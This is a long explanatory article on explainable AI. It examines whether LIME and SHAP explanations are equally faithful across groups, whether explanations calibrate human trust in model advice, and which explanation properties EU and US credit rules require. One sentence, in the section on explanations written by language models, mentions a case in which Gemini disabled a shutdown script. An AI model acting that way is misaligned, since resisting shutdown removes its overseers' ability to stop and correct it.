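Errors in opposite directions cancel out when explanations are used to estimate the difference between two groups' average predictions. LIME's explanations of the income model were much less accurate for one sex, but an estimate based on them would have been off by only 0.8 points. Explanations can therefore be good enough for judging how a model treats whole groups while misleading many of the individuals who receive them.

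When Balagopalan and colleagues limited LIME and SHAP to fewer features, the fidelity differences between groups grew. Retraining LIME's linear function with more weight on the cases it had got wrong reduced the differences for three of the four neural networks but did not eliminate them. Training another explanation method, a small decision tree, on equal numbers of cases from each group did not consistently help.

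Dai and colleagues compared six methods on more properties, using data about credit, school performance and reoffending, with a linear model and a neural network for each dataset. Of 162 comparisons between a majority and a minority group, 30 showed a statistically significant difference, whereas chance alone would produce about eight. The table shows where the differences appeared.

| Property | How Dai and colleagues measured it | Significant differences |
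|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | change in output when noise is added to features outside the explanation's top five | 11 of 36 |
| Faithfulness, linear models only | overlap between the explanation's top five features and the model's | 2 of 18 |
| Sparsity | number of features with more than negligible importance | 11 of 36 |
| Robustness | change in the explanation when noise is added to the input | 5 of 36 |
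| Consistency | change in the explanation when the method runs again on the same input | 1 of 36 |

Each test compared averages from five random splits of the same data, so a significant difference recurred across splits but could still be small. Dai and colleagues point out that a difference in sparsity is not necessarily unfair. If the model uses more features for one group, forcing the explanations for both groups to be equally short would make them less faithful.

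The two teams got different results for SHAP because they tested different things. Balagopalan and colleagues found no differences between groups when SHAP used all the features, while Dai and colleagues found significant differences in 29.6% of their comparisons, more than for any other method except integrated gradients. SHAP's contributions always add up to the model's output, so it passes any test of whether the explanation reproduces that output, but it can still rank the features less accurately for one group than for another. A bank checking its explanations for fairness has to measure the aspect its customers or auditors rely on.

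Nobody in these studies used the explanations to make a decision. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer whose accuracy depended on the quality of the explanations. They found that when the explanations' fidelity differed more between men and women, so did the accuracy of the officer's decisions. They estimate that unequal explanations would cause more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants. But they took the officer's behaviour from experiments on another task, and real officers might rely on explanations less or notice that some are poor.

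### Equal predictions, unequal recourse

Explanations can also be unfair even when they are all accurate. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) describes two hypothetical groups with the same average income, but incomes vary more in one group than in the other. A bank approves anyone whose income is above the average, and this rule predicts perfectly who deserves credit. Half of each group gets approved, so the predictions satisfy several common definitions of fairness.

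Now suppose incomes in both groups follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 2 in the other. The average refused applicant is then 0.8 below the threshold in the first group and 1.6 below it in the second. Advice to earn more would be correct for everyone, but refused applicants in the group with more varied incomes would need a raise twice as large, on average. Conversely, refused applicants in two groups can need equally large raises on average while the bank refuses far more people from one of the groups.

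Earlier researchers measured this kind of unfairness by comparing the groups' average distance from approval. Von Kügelgen and colleagues replace distance with the cost of the cheapest action, including its effects on other features:

unfairness = largest difference between groups in the average cost of recourse

In the loan example, an applicant one point short of approval had to wait only about 0.71 years if time in the job also brought raises. If employers give no such raises to another group, an applicant from that group who is also one point short has to wait a full year, a difference that shows up only in the causal measure.

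An average can hide unequal treatment within a group, so von Kügelgen and colleagues also propose a stricter criterion for individuals. It requires that recourse take each person the same effort as it would if they belonged to the other group. In a case study of census data, they found unequal recourse by both criteria, assuming their causal model was right.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that subsidies or tax breaks for the disadvantaged group may be more appropriate than changing the model when social conditions make it harder for that group to get a favorable decision. In the loan example, the bank could lower its threshold for people whose employers withhold raises, but someone else would have to stop the employers from withholding them.

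### Do explanations make models fairer?

Deck and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* that claims about explanations improving fairness are often vague or unsupported. "Explanations promote fairness" could mean that they help auditors discover when a model uses forbidden features, that they give refused applicants from every group useful advice, or that they make customers feel fairly treated. Evidence for one of these claims does not support the others.

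Explanations can conceal unfairness. Dai and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built openly discriminatory models whose bias LIME and SHAP failed to reveal. Both methods test a model on unrealistic inputs, so a lender could mislead an auditor with a model that treats those inputs fairly and real applicants unfairly. Using an explanation method that stays close to real data is a safeguard against this.

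An explanation also cannot determine what counts as fair. Zhang and colleagues point out that some formal definitions of fairness conflict. One requires that approved applicants from every group repay equally often. Another requires that the bank approve the same share of people who would repay in every group, and the same share of those who would not. When the groups' overall repayment rates differ, an imperfect model generally cannot meet both requirements. Someone has to choose between them on ethical or legal grounds before an auditor can look for a violation.

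Zhang and colleagues still see a limited role for explanations in finding unfairness. An auditor can count approvals by group without an explanation method, but the count does not show which features cause a difference between groups. Feature attribution can narrow the search to a few features, which the auditor can then test directly.

This limited role has some experimental support, since participants in XAIsim2real found forbidden features most reliably with faithful explanations. Results from realistic work are less encouraging. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus et al., 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. No version made their decisions more accurate than no explanation did, although explanations made them more confident. The participants judged individual cases, not the model's fairness,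 so the study does not show that auditors would fail. But it suggests that choosing the right version of SHAP will not be enough if auditors cannot draw the right conclusions from it.

### The properties this goal needs

An auditor has to decide whether to look for direct use of a protected feature or for use of a proxy for it, because the two searches need different degrees of manifold closeness. Fairness of explanations is important for both searches, but Hashemi and colleagues' mapping does not include it.

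| Property | Looking for direct use of a protected feature | Looking for a stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | essential | essential |
| Fairness of explanations | essential; auditors should measure faithfulness separately for each group | essential, for the same reason |
| Manifold closeness | can hide the answer by giving credit to unused features, but protects against models built to deceive | needed; favouring typical cases can still hide bias against a rare group |
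| Causality | not required | needed to explain why the stand-in is related to the protected feature |
| Sparsity | risky, since a short explanation may omit the protected feature | risky, since related features share the credit and each may look unimportant |
| Actionability | not required; nobody can change their ethnicity | not required |
| Robustness | secondary | secondary |
| Model agnosticism | useful to outside auditors who cannot see inside the model | useful, for the same reason |
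| Run time | rarely important | can limit the use of conditional values |

For a refused applicant, fairness also means that the advice is no harder to follow than the advice given to other groups. Checking this requires measuring how much effort recourse takes for each group, which neither kind of Shapley value does.

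## Explanations for deciding when to trust a model

In Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study, explanations made fraud reviewers more confident but no more accurate. Trust in a model can also grow without decisions improving. Calibrating trust means getting people to rely on a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, whereas raising trust means getting them to rely on it more. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues that higher trust is not desirable in itself, because people's judgments should match what the system can do. It also notes that the trust people report can differ from how much they rely on the system.

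Many practitioners have used explanations to raise trust, including 20 of the 34 whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed. Hashemi and colleagues also write about earning trust.

### What calibration adds

A hypothetical loan officer sees a model's recommendation for each applicant and either accepts it or decides alone. The model is correct for 80% of applicants. Deciding alone, the officer would be correct for 70%, both when the model is right and when it is wrong.

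| Recommendations the officer accepts | Model's errors corrected | Errors the officer adds | Correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| half, regardless of whether they are right | 7 | 12 | 75 |
| 90%, regardless of whether they are right | 1.4 | 2.4 | 79 |
| 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones | 8.4 | 2.4 | 86 |

Raising trust helps here because the model is more accurate than the officer, but the bank would get 80 correct decisions by removing the officer. An officer can do better than the model alone only by accepting right recommendations more often than wrong ones.

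*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin et al., 2023) proves a general version of this. Suppose people accept predictions according to how convincing the explanations are, and explanations for wrong predictions are as convincing as those for right ones. Then a person and a model together cannot be more accurate than the better of the two.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier experiments in which people did better with an AI system that explained its advice than they did alone, but the AI alone would have done better still. In one, people working alone spotted fake reviews with 51% accuracy, people with AI help reached 75%, and the AI alone reached 87%. Explanations can produce such gains just by making people defer to the AI more often.

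### The dispute over convincingness

Convincingness, which many researchers call plausibility, is a natural property to want in an explanation meant to raise trust. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separating it from faithfulness. They advise against asking people whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. People's ratings therefore measure how convincing an explanation is.

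Explanations can improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with the more sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though no explanation reflected how the system had reached its answer.

This example shows that calibrated trust does not strictly require faithfulness. But a system that could identify its wrong answers could simply correct them or warn the user.

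Jin and colleagues go further and recommend that researchers stop using convincingness as a criterion for judging or improving explanation methods. Of 181 papers in Nauta and colleagues' review that measured explanation quality, 68 measured convincingness, more than any other property. Researchers often measure it by asking people to mark the important part of an image and calculating how much the explanation overlaps with that part.

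Jin and colleagues object that comparing explanations with human markings tests the wrong thing. An explanation method is a tool for inspecting the model, which may not reason as people do. Their example is a network that identifies a bee from the flower it is sitting on. An explanation that highlights the flower and names it in words is easy to understand, but it scores badly because people would have marked the bee. A user who sees this explanation learns that the network may fail on a bee in flight. A researcher who selects methods by their overlap with human markings would discard that warning.

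Jin and colleagues worry mainly about convincing explanations of wrong predictions, which they call misleading explanations. These can arise even if the explanation method is faithful. If the bank's model approves an applicant because of a high income and the applicant later defaults, the explanation "high income" was both true and persuasive. Explanations that don't have to be faithful can do more damage. Jin and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which such explanations increased 47 law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions.

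Jin and colleagues also argue that convincing explanations eventually destroy trust in the whole system, because users feel deceived when a well-explained prediction turns out to be wrong. They base this argument on theories of how trust develops, and it holds only if users discover the errors. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its officers might go on trusting a bad model for years.

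The argument for convincingness is that people ignore explanations they cannot make sense of. Dembinsky and colleagues require it because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. Jin and colleagues concede that familiar features aid understanding, whereas users cannot draw any conclusion from a heat map with no recognisable pattern. People can also trust a model too little. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust was low reduced wrongful rejection of the AI's advice by 13% to 31% in those cases. Always showing them worked less well and sometimes led people to rely on the AI too much.

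These arguments support making explanations understandable more than making them agree with expectations. For example, "The network relied on the flower" is easy to understand but is a poor reason to trust the answer. Agreement is also hard to measure fairly. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that researchers usually compare an explanation with a single human one, although several may be valid, and that what seems reasonable depends on the reader's expertise.

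Jin and colleagues see a use for convincing explanations, provided they are more convincing when the model is right than when it is wrong. They want researchers to look for methods that produce such explanations.

### Beer reviews, book reviews and law-school questions

Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people decide when to accept an AI's advice. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks and chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 Amazon book reviews was positive, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. After screening, each condition had about 100 people.

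Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage, and others also saw explanations. For the reviews, LIME or a human expert picked out words or phrases that supported the recommendation. For the LSAT, an expert wrote a short argument for the recommended answer. Some participants also saw the case for the AI's second choice. In an "adaptive" version, this counterargument appeared only when the AI was less confident. Participants in the review tasks earned a bonus for accuracy above 90%, so always following the AI, which was right 84% of the time, would not earn it.

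| Task | AI accuracy | People's accuracy alone, in pilot tests | Effect of explaining the recommendation when it was wrong | Share who found the AI useful: confidence only / adaptive expert explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 84% | 87% | less accurate decisions | 57% / 70% |
| Book reviews | 84% | 85% | decisions 5% more accurate | 49% / 65% |
| LSAT | 65% | 67% | less accurate decisions | 45% / 63% |

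On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's confidence reached 89% accuracy, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people working alone in the main experiment. People who also saw LIME explanations of the recommendation reached 88%, which was not significantly different. None of the explanations significantly improved overall accuracy in any task. They tended to help people accept correct advice, but for beer reviews and the LSAT they also led people to accept more wrong advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. More people found the AI useful when it gave adaptive expert explanations, though their decisions were not significantly better.

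The book reviews were an exception. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found the AI's mistakes there obvious and learned to rely on it less. All participants in a task saw the same questions, and the AI was wrong about only eight of the 50 reviews in each set and seven of the 20 LSAT questions. The effect of explaining wrong advice could therefore depend on which mistakes were in the sample.

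In every task, people and AI together were more accurate than either alone. This is consistent with the proof by Jin and colleagues, because participants could read the text and see the AI's confidence, so they did not have to decide whether to accept its advice by how convincing the explanation was. But the experiment shows that explanations should be compared with a plain confidence figure, which is much easier to provide.

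### Explanations that improve reliance

Later studies suggest that the kind of explanation matters, and that asking people to think may work better than giving them reasons. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several kinds of decision support. Showing how certain the AI was and having the AI ask the user questions each improved calibration significantly, but written explanations did not.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that people relied less on wrong advice when the system's design made them think analytically than when it only gave them explanations. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited most. Participants also tended to perform better with the systems they liked and trusted less.

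Examples may help more than lists of important features. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two earlier experiments with non-experts, one using tables of personal data and the other using text. Only explanations that showed similar cases improved overall performance. In the experiment with tables, people who saw the important features highlighted did worse than the control group. This may be because a similar case with a known outcome is evidence about the right answer, whereas a highlighted feature only supports the model's answer.

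*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a question-answering study, found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%. The AI's stated confidence did not strongly predict when people switched, so a confidence figure is probably not always enough. Both results fit the idea that explanations improve calibration when they give people something to check.

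### Explanations written by language models

The LSAT explanations in Bansal and colleagues' study were unfaithful by design. An expert argued for each possible answer without knowing how the AI chose its answer. People could have checked the arguments against the questions, but seeing them still led people to accept more wrong answers.

A language model that explains its own answer can create the same problem, since its explanation may have played no part in producing the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an earlier form of this risk, in which developers train a separate text generator on human-written explanations. The training rewards text that resembles a human explanation, whether or not it accurately describes the model.

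Readers may take good writing as a sign that a model is competent. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent explanations by GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when its recommendations were wrong. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so deferring to them does less harm on average, but a well-written explanation could make the remaining mistakes harder to notice.

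Fluency may also mislead people about how much they understand. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that people can mistake the experience of reading a detailed, confident explanation for understanding the subject. The paper also cites evidence that explanations can help people decide what to delegate to a model if the explanations make clear how the model's reasoning differs from their own.

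*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* defends generated explanations that fit the user's situation but don't strictly match the algorithm, partly because users in the study never asked how the algorithm worked. Experts interviewed for the paper distinguished adding correct background information from inventing something false, and one warned that a false explanation could be especially dangerous in medicine. Users' lack of interest in the algorithm is weak evidence that they don't need to know about it, because people who have never seen a misleading explanation have little reason to ask for protection from one.

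Written reasoning can still be a useful clue, as it was when Gemini disabled a shutdown script. In that case, Google DeepMind's researchers could check their suspicion by changing the prompt, but someone who receives a single answer from a chatbot usually cannot run such a test and can only check the answer's facts and argument.

### Do shorter and faster explanations earn trust?

The evidence is mixed on whether shorter explanations lead to more trust. Hashemi and colleagues say they do, because they are easier to understand. In a study they cite by Meza Martínez and colleagues, non-experts found LIME simple and intuitive and SHAP complex, though informative once they understood it. But in the Swedish credit study, people trusted the SHAP prototype most. The radiology study suggests that detail can increase trust, and the apartment-price experiments found that people followed a simple visible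 model no more closely than a complicated hidden one.

Short explanations can also make calibration worse by leaving out evidence against the prediction. Bansal and colleagues describe a review that opens with praise but ends negatively. If the AI highlights only the praise, a reader may stop there and accept its wrong answer. In their pilot study, highlighting evidence for both answers made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but it also helped them less when the AI was right.

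Hashemi and colleagues expect faster explanations to earn more trust, though they concede that no clear study connects speed to trust. Related experiments have varied how quickly an algorithm gives its answer.

In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) slowed down an algorithm that gave advice on simple visual recognition tasks. With the slower algorithm, people followed good advice more and bad advice somewhat less, so their reliance was better calibrated. In interviews, participants said they used the wait to think about the task and compare their own estimates with the algorithm's. The experiment delayed the advice, so it does not show whether delaying an explanation would have the same effect.

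*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people in total. Participants judged slow algorithmic predictions to be less accurate than fast ones and were less willing to rely on them. In the first two studies, participants imagined working in university admissions or sales and read that a prediction had arrived "immediately" or "after a long pause". The effects on perceived accuracy were small, at 0.11 and 0.14 in standardised units. When the predictions came from human colleagues, participants judged the slow ones to be more accurate. The researchers' explanation is that people think prediction is hard for humans but easy for algorithms, so they don't see an algorithm's slowness as a sign of a better prediction.

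Chatbots may be different. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use GPT-4o for writing or advice, with a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each answer began. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers less thoughtful than the other groups did (5.76 out of 7, against 6.09 and 6.11), and less useful than the 9-second group did. The delay had no significant effect on trust. These results may differ from those of Efendić and colleagues partly because each person experienced only one delay, whereas participants in the first two Efendić studies could compare fast predictions with slow ones.

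Speed therefore doesn't reliably raise trust, and in the only one of these experiments that compared good advice with bad, the results favoured the slower algorithm. An explanation still has to arrive before the user decides.

### Which properties help calibrate trust

Hashemi and colleagues' list omits the most direct measure of calibration, which is the share of right recommendations that people accept minus the share of wrong ones they accept. The loan officer who accepts 90% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones scores 50 points, while an officer who accepts 90% of both scores zero. A bank could measure this on past loans whose outcomes it knows, showing explanations to one group of officers and only the model's confidence to another.

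| Property | Raising trust | Calibrating trust |
|---|---|---|
| Convincingness | often effective, even when the model is wrong | helps only if explanations of right predictions are more convincing |
| Faithfulness | not required | can reveal a bad reason, if the user recognises it; can also make a wrong prediction look sensible |
| Sparsity | mixed evidence | risky if it removes evidence against the prediction |
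| Run time | mixed evidence from delayed answers; explanations untested | slower advice helped in simple visual tasks; explanations untested |
| Fairness of explanations | not required | needed if people are to judge the model equally well for every group |
| Actionability, causality, manifold closeness, model agnosticism and robustness | not tested separately in these experiments | not tested separately in these experiments |

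## Explanations for meeting legal duties

A bank can choose whether to use explanations to build trust, but the law requires it to give some explanations. Hashemi and colleagues found no legal requirement that explanations be sparse or quick to compute, although their mapping lists both properties under law. The rules on refused credit in the European Union and the United States support this finding for computing time but not for sparsity.

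### A refused telephone contract

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts important decisions made entirely by automated means. When a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Article 12(1) requires this information to be concise, intelligible and in plain language.

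*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the European Union's highest court (the CJEU), settled much of what this means. A mobile operator had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score it disclosed contradicted the assessment, suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

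An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the agency should disclose her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. To let her check this, the agency would also have to list scores it had calculated in the same way over a year.

The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough to meet this duty. The judges suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, although its main purpose here is to help her contest the decision.

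The judgment therefore supports both faithfulness and brevity, which can conflict. Thomas Helbing's *General Requirements for the Information (Article 12 GDPR)* describes the same tension within Article 12, between giving correct and complete information and making it easy to understand.

A short explanation can leave out the factor that contains a mistake. Suppose the bank has recorded the loan applicant's debt as 10,000 euros when it should be 5,000. With the right figure, the score would be 6 + 2 − 1.5 = 6.5, and the bank would approve the loan. But SHAP gives debt a contribution of +3, so an explanation that listed only the factors that lowered the score would omit debt. To contest the refusal, the applicant also needs to see the data, which Article 15 separately entitles them to.

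### The AI Act in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act contains another right to an explanation. Under Article 86, people significantly affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation using the system must provide them. Annex III of the Act lists assessing creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

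Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right. A loan applicant would therefore rely on the GDPR if the refusal was automatic, and on Article 86 if a loan officer refused them after consulting a model.

It is doubtful whether that second applicant can use the right yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A few days earlier, however, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had amended it to postpone most duties for high-risk systems. COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI* lists creditworthiness assessment among the uses affected.

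| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 12, 15 and 22 | in force |
| AI Act, Article 4: training staff to understand AI | in force, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86: explaining individual decisions | formally applicable since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 11, 13, 14 and 26: technical documentation, instructions, human oversight and duties of users, for Annex III systems | postponed to 2 December 2027 |

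The postponement does not cover Article 86. But Article 111(2), also amended, exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules take effect, unless the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. A literal reading would exempt a bank's existing lending model from Article 86 too, at least until December 2027. One could object that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 by name if they had wanted to. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply.

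A separate proposal would amend the GDPR itself. It was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, as Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. Under Section 1002.9(b)(2), it is not enough to tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, adds several details:

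- The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision.
- No particular number of reasons is required, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.

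CustomsMobile, which reprints the regulation and last checked it for updates on 24 August 2026, still lists the last of these rules.

The CFPB accepts two ways of choosing the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. For the loan applicant, with an invented average for those who just passed, the comparison is:

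| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Years in job | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Debt | −3 | −6 | −3 |
| Total | 5 | 7 | 6 |

Compared with all applicants, this applicant falls short by 3 points on years in the job and 2 on income, so the notice would give those two reasons. Compared with applicants who just passed, the applicant falls short only on income, so the notice would give only that reason. The bank could lawfully send either notice.

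The differences from the average of all applicants are −2, −3 and +3, which are exactly the SHAP values for this refusal. SHAP therefore reproduces an officially accepted method when the model is a simple sum. A neural network does not award separate points for each factor, so a lender that uses one needs a substitute. The comments do not specify which substitutes would be similar enough.

Neither notice mentions debt, although paying off 3,333 euros of it would be enough to get the loan. A lawful list of reasons can therefore be faithful and short without showing the applicant how to get the loan. The CFPB gives "age of automobile" as an example of a reason that lenders must disclose when it is the real one, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness.

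### Short explanations and deadlines

These rules contradict Hashemi and colleagues on sparsity. The GDPR requires concise information, and the CJEU rejected complete descriptions partly because they are too long. The clearest counterexample is the US Fair Credit Reporting Act. A lender that used a credit score in a refusal must disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. The lender must also explain the refusal itself, and the CFPB warns that meeting one duty does not satisfy the other.

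Conciseness is not quite the same as sparsity, since a clear paragraph about three features could be both concise and intelligible. Under the American rules, a lender with three principal reasons also cannot disclose only one, so a method that always returned the two most important features would be sparse but sometimes unlawful.

Hashemi and colleagues are right that the law does not limit computing time, but it does set deadlines for replies. Regulation B allows 30 days. The GDPR gives organisations one month to answer a request, which they can extend by two months in complex cases, according to ISW Legal's *Transparent information and modalities*.

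Such deadlines rarely restrict the choice of method. If a bank refused 10,000 people in 30 days and used one computer to explain the refusals one after another, the computer would have more than four minutes for each. An exact SHAP calculation with 30 features would take about 18 minutes at a million model outputs a second, so the bank would need an approximation or a few more computers. In practice, the computer would have less time, because the bank must also make the decision, check the reasons and send the notice within the 30 days.

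### Three attempts to connect law and properties

Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé (2025), in *How should an explanation be?*, derive five legal requirements from European law and match them to five technical properties. Two of the legal requirements concern the choice of method. Normativity means giving the type of information that the applicable laws require, and purposefulness means serving the aims of those laws. The other three concern the result, which should be truthful, intelligible and accessible.

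Their procedure has three stages. An organisation first uses the laws and their purposes to choose an explanation method. It then checks whether the explanation is truthful and intelligible. Truthfulness requires faithfulness, robustness, accuracy on new cases and "homogeneity" (equal faithfulness for different groups). Intelligibility depends on how complex the explanation is. Finally, the organisation checks the result against the law again and starts over if necessary.

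This gives fairness of explanations a legal basis. Including accuracy is more doubtful. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues measure accuracy by comparing the explanation's predictions with the true outcomes. If the bank's model wrongly predicts that someone will default, a faithful explanation has to reproduce that mistake. An explanation that correctly predicted repayment would score better on accuracy but would hide the reason for the refusal, which the applicant needs in order to contest the decision.

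They also treat Article 4 of the AI Act, on AI literacy, as a general obligation to make systems explainable. The 2026 amendment weakens this argument because organisations now only have to support their staff's understanding of AI, not guarantee a particular level of it.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) uses a scoring system based on the AI Act to rate ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and the researchers then reviewed the literature and changed every score. The final scores are therefore the judgments of three people, intended only for comparing these ten methods.

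The researchers also decided which properties each article requires. In their reading, Article 86 requires explanations that include only features the model used, omit none that mattered, stay stable and are sparse. It partly requires resistance to deliberate manipulation. They consider sparsity unnecessary for the technical documentation under Article 11, which has to be detailed. For each group of properties (faithfulness, robustness and complexity), they calculate

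group score = Σ λ × (score / 5) / Σ λ

where λ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial one. The overall score is the average of the groups. For SHAP under Article 86, the groups score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, which gives 0.80.

The table shows four of the ten methods. Anchors produces short if-then rules, and DiCE produces several different counterfactual explanations. The last column applies the same formula without the robustness group.

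| Method | Only features used | No important omissions | Stability | Resistance to manipulation | Sparsity | Article 86 score | Score without robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| DiCE | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

SHAP ranks first only on the assumption that Article 86 requires robustness, a word the article does not contain. Without the robustness group, Anchors ranks first and DiCE ties with SHAP. Sovrano and colleagues found that shifting the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not change their rankings, but they did not test removing a requirement or changing the 1-to-5 scores.

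SHAP's perfect score for including only features the model used is also questionable, because conditional Shapley values gave half the credit to ethnic group in the example of the lender whose model did not use it. A bank that relied on the score could choose SHAP, use the conditional version, and name a factor that had played no part. Sovrano and colleagues caution that the scores do not prove compliance and depend on careful implementation.

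Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, in *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, use a flowchart instead of scores. They reduce an earlier list of 17 properties, which extended the Co-12, to six: faithfulness, robustness, intuitiveness, verifiability (whether experts can compare the explanation with what they know), actionability and scalability (which includes computing time). Faithfulness is always required. Whether the others are required depends on how the system is used and who receives the explanation.

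One example is a school that wants to use a camera system to detect cheating in exams. Because the system is a form of surveillance, its explanations should be intuitive for the students. The school also wants to compare the system's decisions with its teachers' experience, so the explanations should also be robust and verifiable.

For the refused loan applicant, the same flowchart selects faithfulness, intuitiveness, verifiability and actionability. It leaves out robustness, which Sovrano and colleagues consider mandatory for explaining such decisions, and includes actionability, which is not on their list. The two teams started from the same law, so at least some of these requirements come from the researchers' views of what would be useful. Actionability, for example, suits an applicant who wants a loan, but Article 86 requires an explanation of the decision the organisation has already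 made.

### Duties that fall on organisations

One objection to all three attempts is that legal duties fall on organisations, and no property of an explanation can fulfil them. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that the law covers the whole decision process, whereas technical properties often concern only the model.

Under the American rules, a bank must give its actual reasons for rejecting an application, even if they didn't come from its scoring model. If an application passes the scoring system but a loan officer then rejects it, the CFPB requires reasons from the officer's assessment, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model would be the wrong one to send. If the bank refuses everyone who has declared bankruptcy, it has to disclose that rule, whatever the model calculated.

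Explaining a decision does not make it lawful. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues distinguish explanations, which describe how an organisation reached a decision, from justifications, which show that it was entitled to decide that way. If a bank refused someone because of their ethnicity, a faithful explanation might reveal this, but the refusal would still be unlawful.

An organisation may not need an explanation method. Krutský and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether the AI Act requires one. A bank that uses the three-term loan formula could write its reasons by hand, and a bank that uses an opaque model could switch to a simpler one.

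One can treat an explanation's properties as necessary but not sufficient for meeting a legal duty. Dun & Bradstreet could not have met its duty with a false account of the assessment, however prompt and clear. The explanation had to be faithful, but the agency also had to deliver it, and the customer needed a way to contest the result. Faithfulness is also necessary when a bank clerk writes the reasons by hand, since a clerk can give false ones too.

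This reply works best for properties that follow from the wording of a law, such as faithfulness, which follows from the phrase "actually applied". It is weaker for robustness, which none of the provisions on individual decisions mentions and a person can hardly check from a single explanation. An auditor who compares many refusals might still need robustness to detect arbitrary reasons.

### The properties each duty supports

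| Property | GDPR | Regulation B | AI Act, Article 86 | AI Act, technical documentation (Article 11, from December 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | required | required | implied, since the explanation must cover the main elements of the decision | implied |
| Sparsity | concise and intelligible | more than four reasons unlikely to help, but no principal reason left out | implied by "main elements" | not required; detail matters more |
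| Run time | no limit; reply due within one month, or three in complex cases | no limit; notice due within 30 days | no limit | no limit |
| Actionability | not required, though showing the effect of different data may be enough | not required | not required; Krutský and colleagues recommend it | not required |
| Robustness | not mentioned | not mentioned | disputed | required, according to Sovrano and colleagues |
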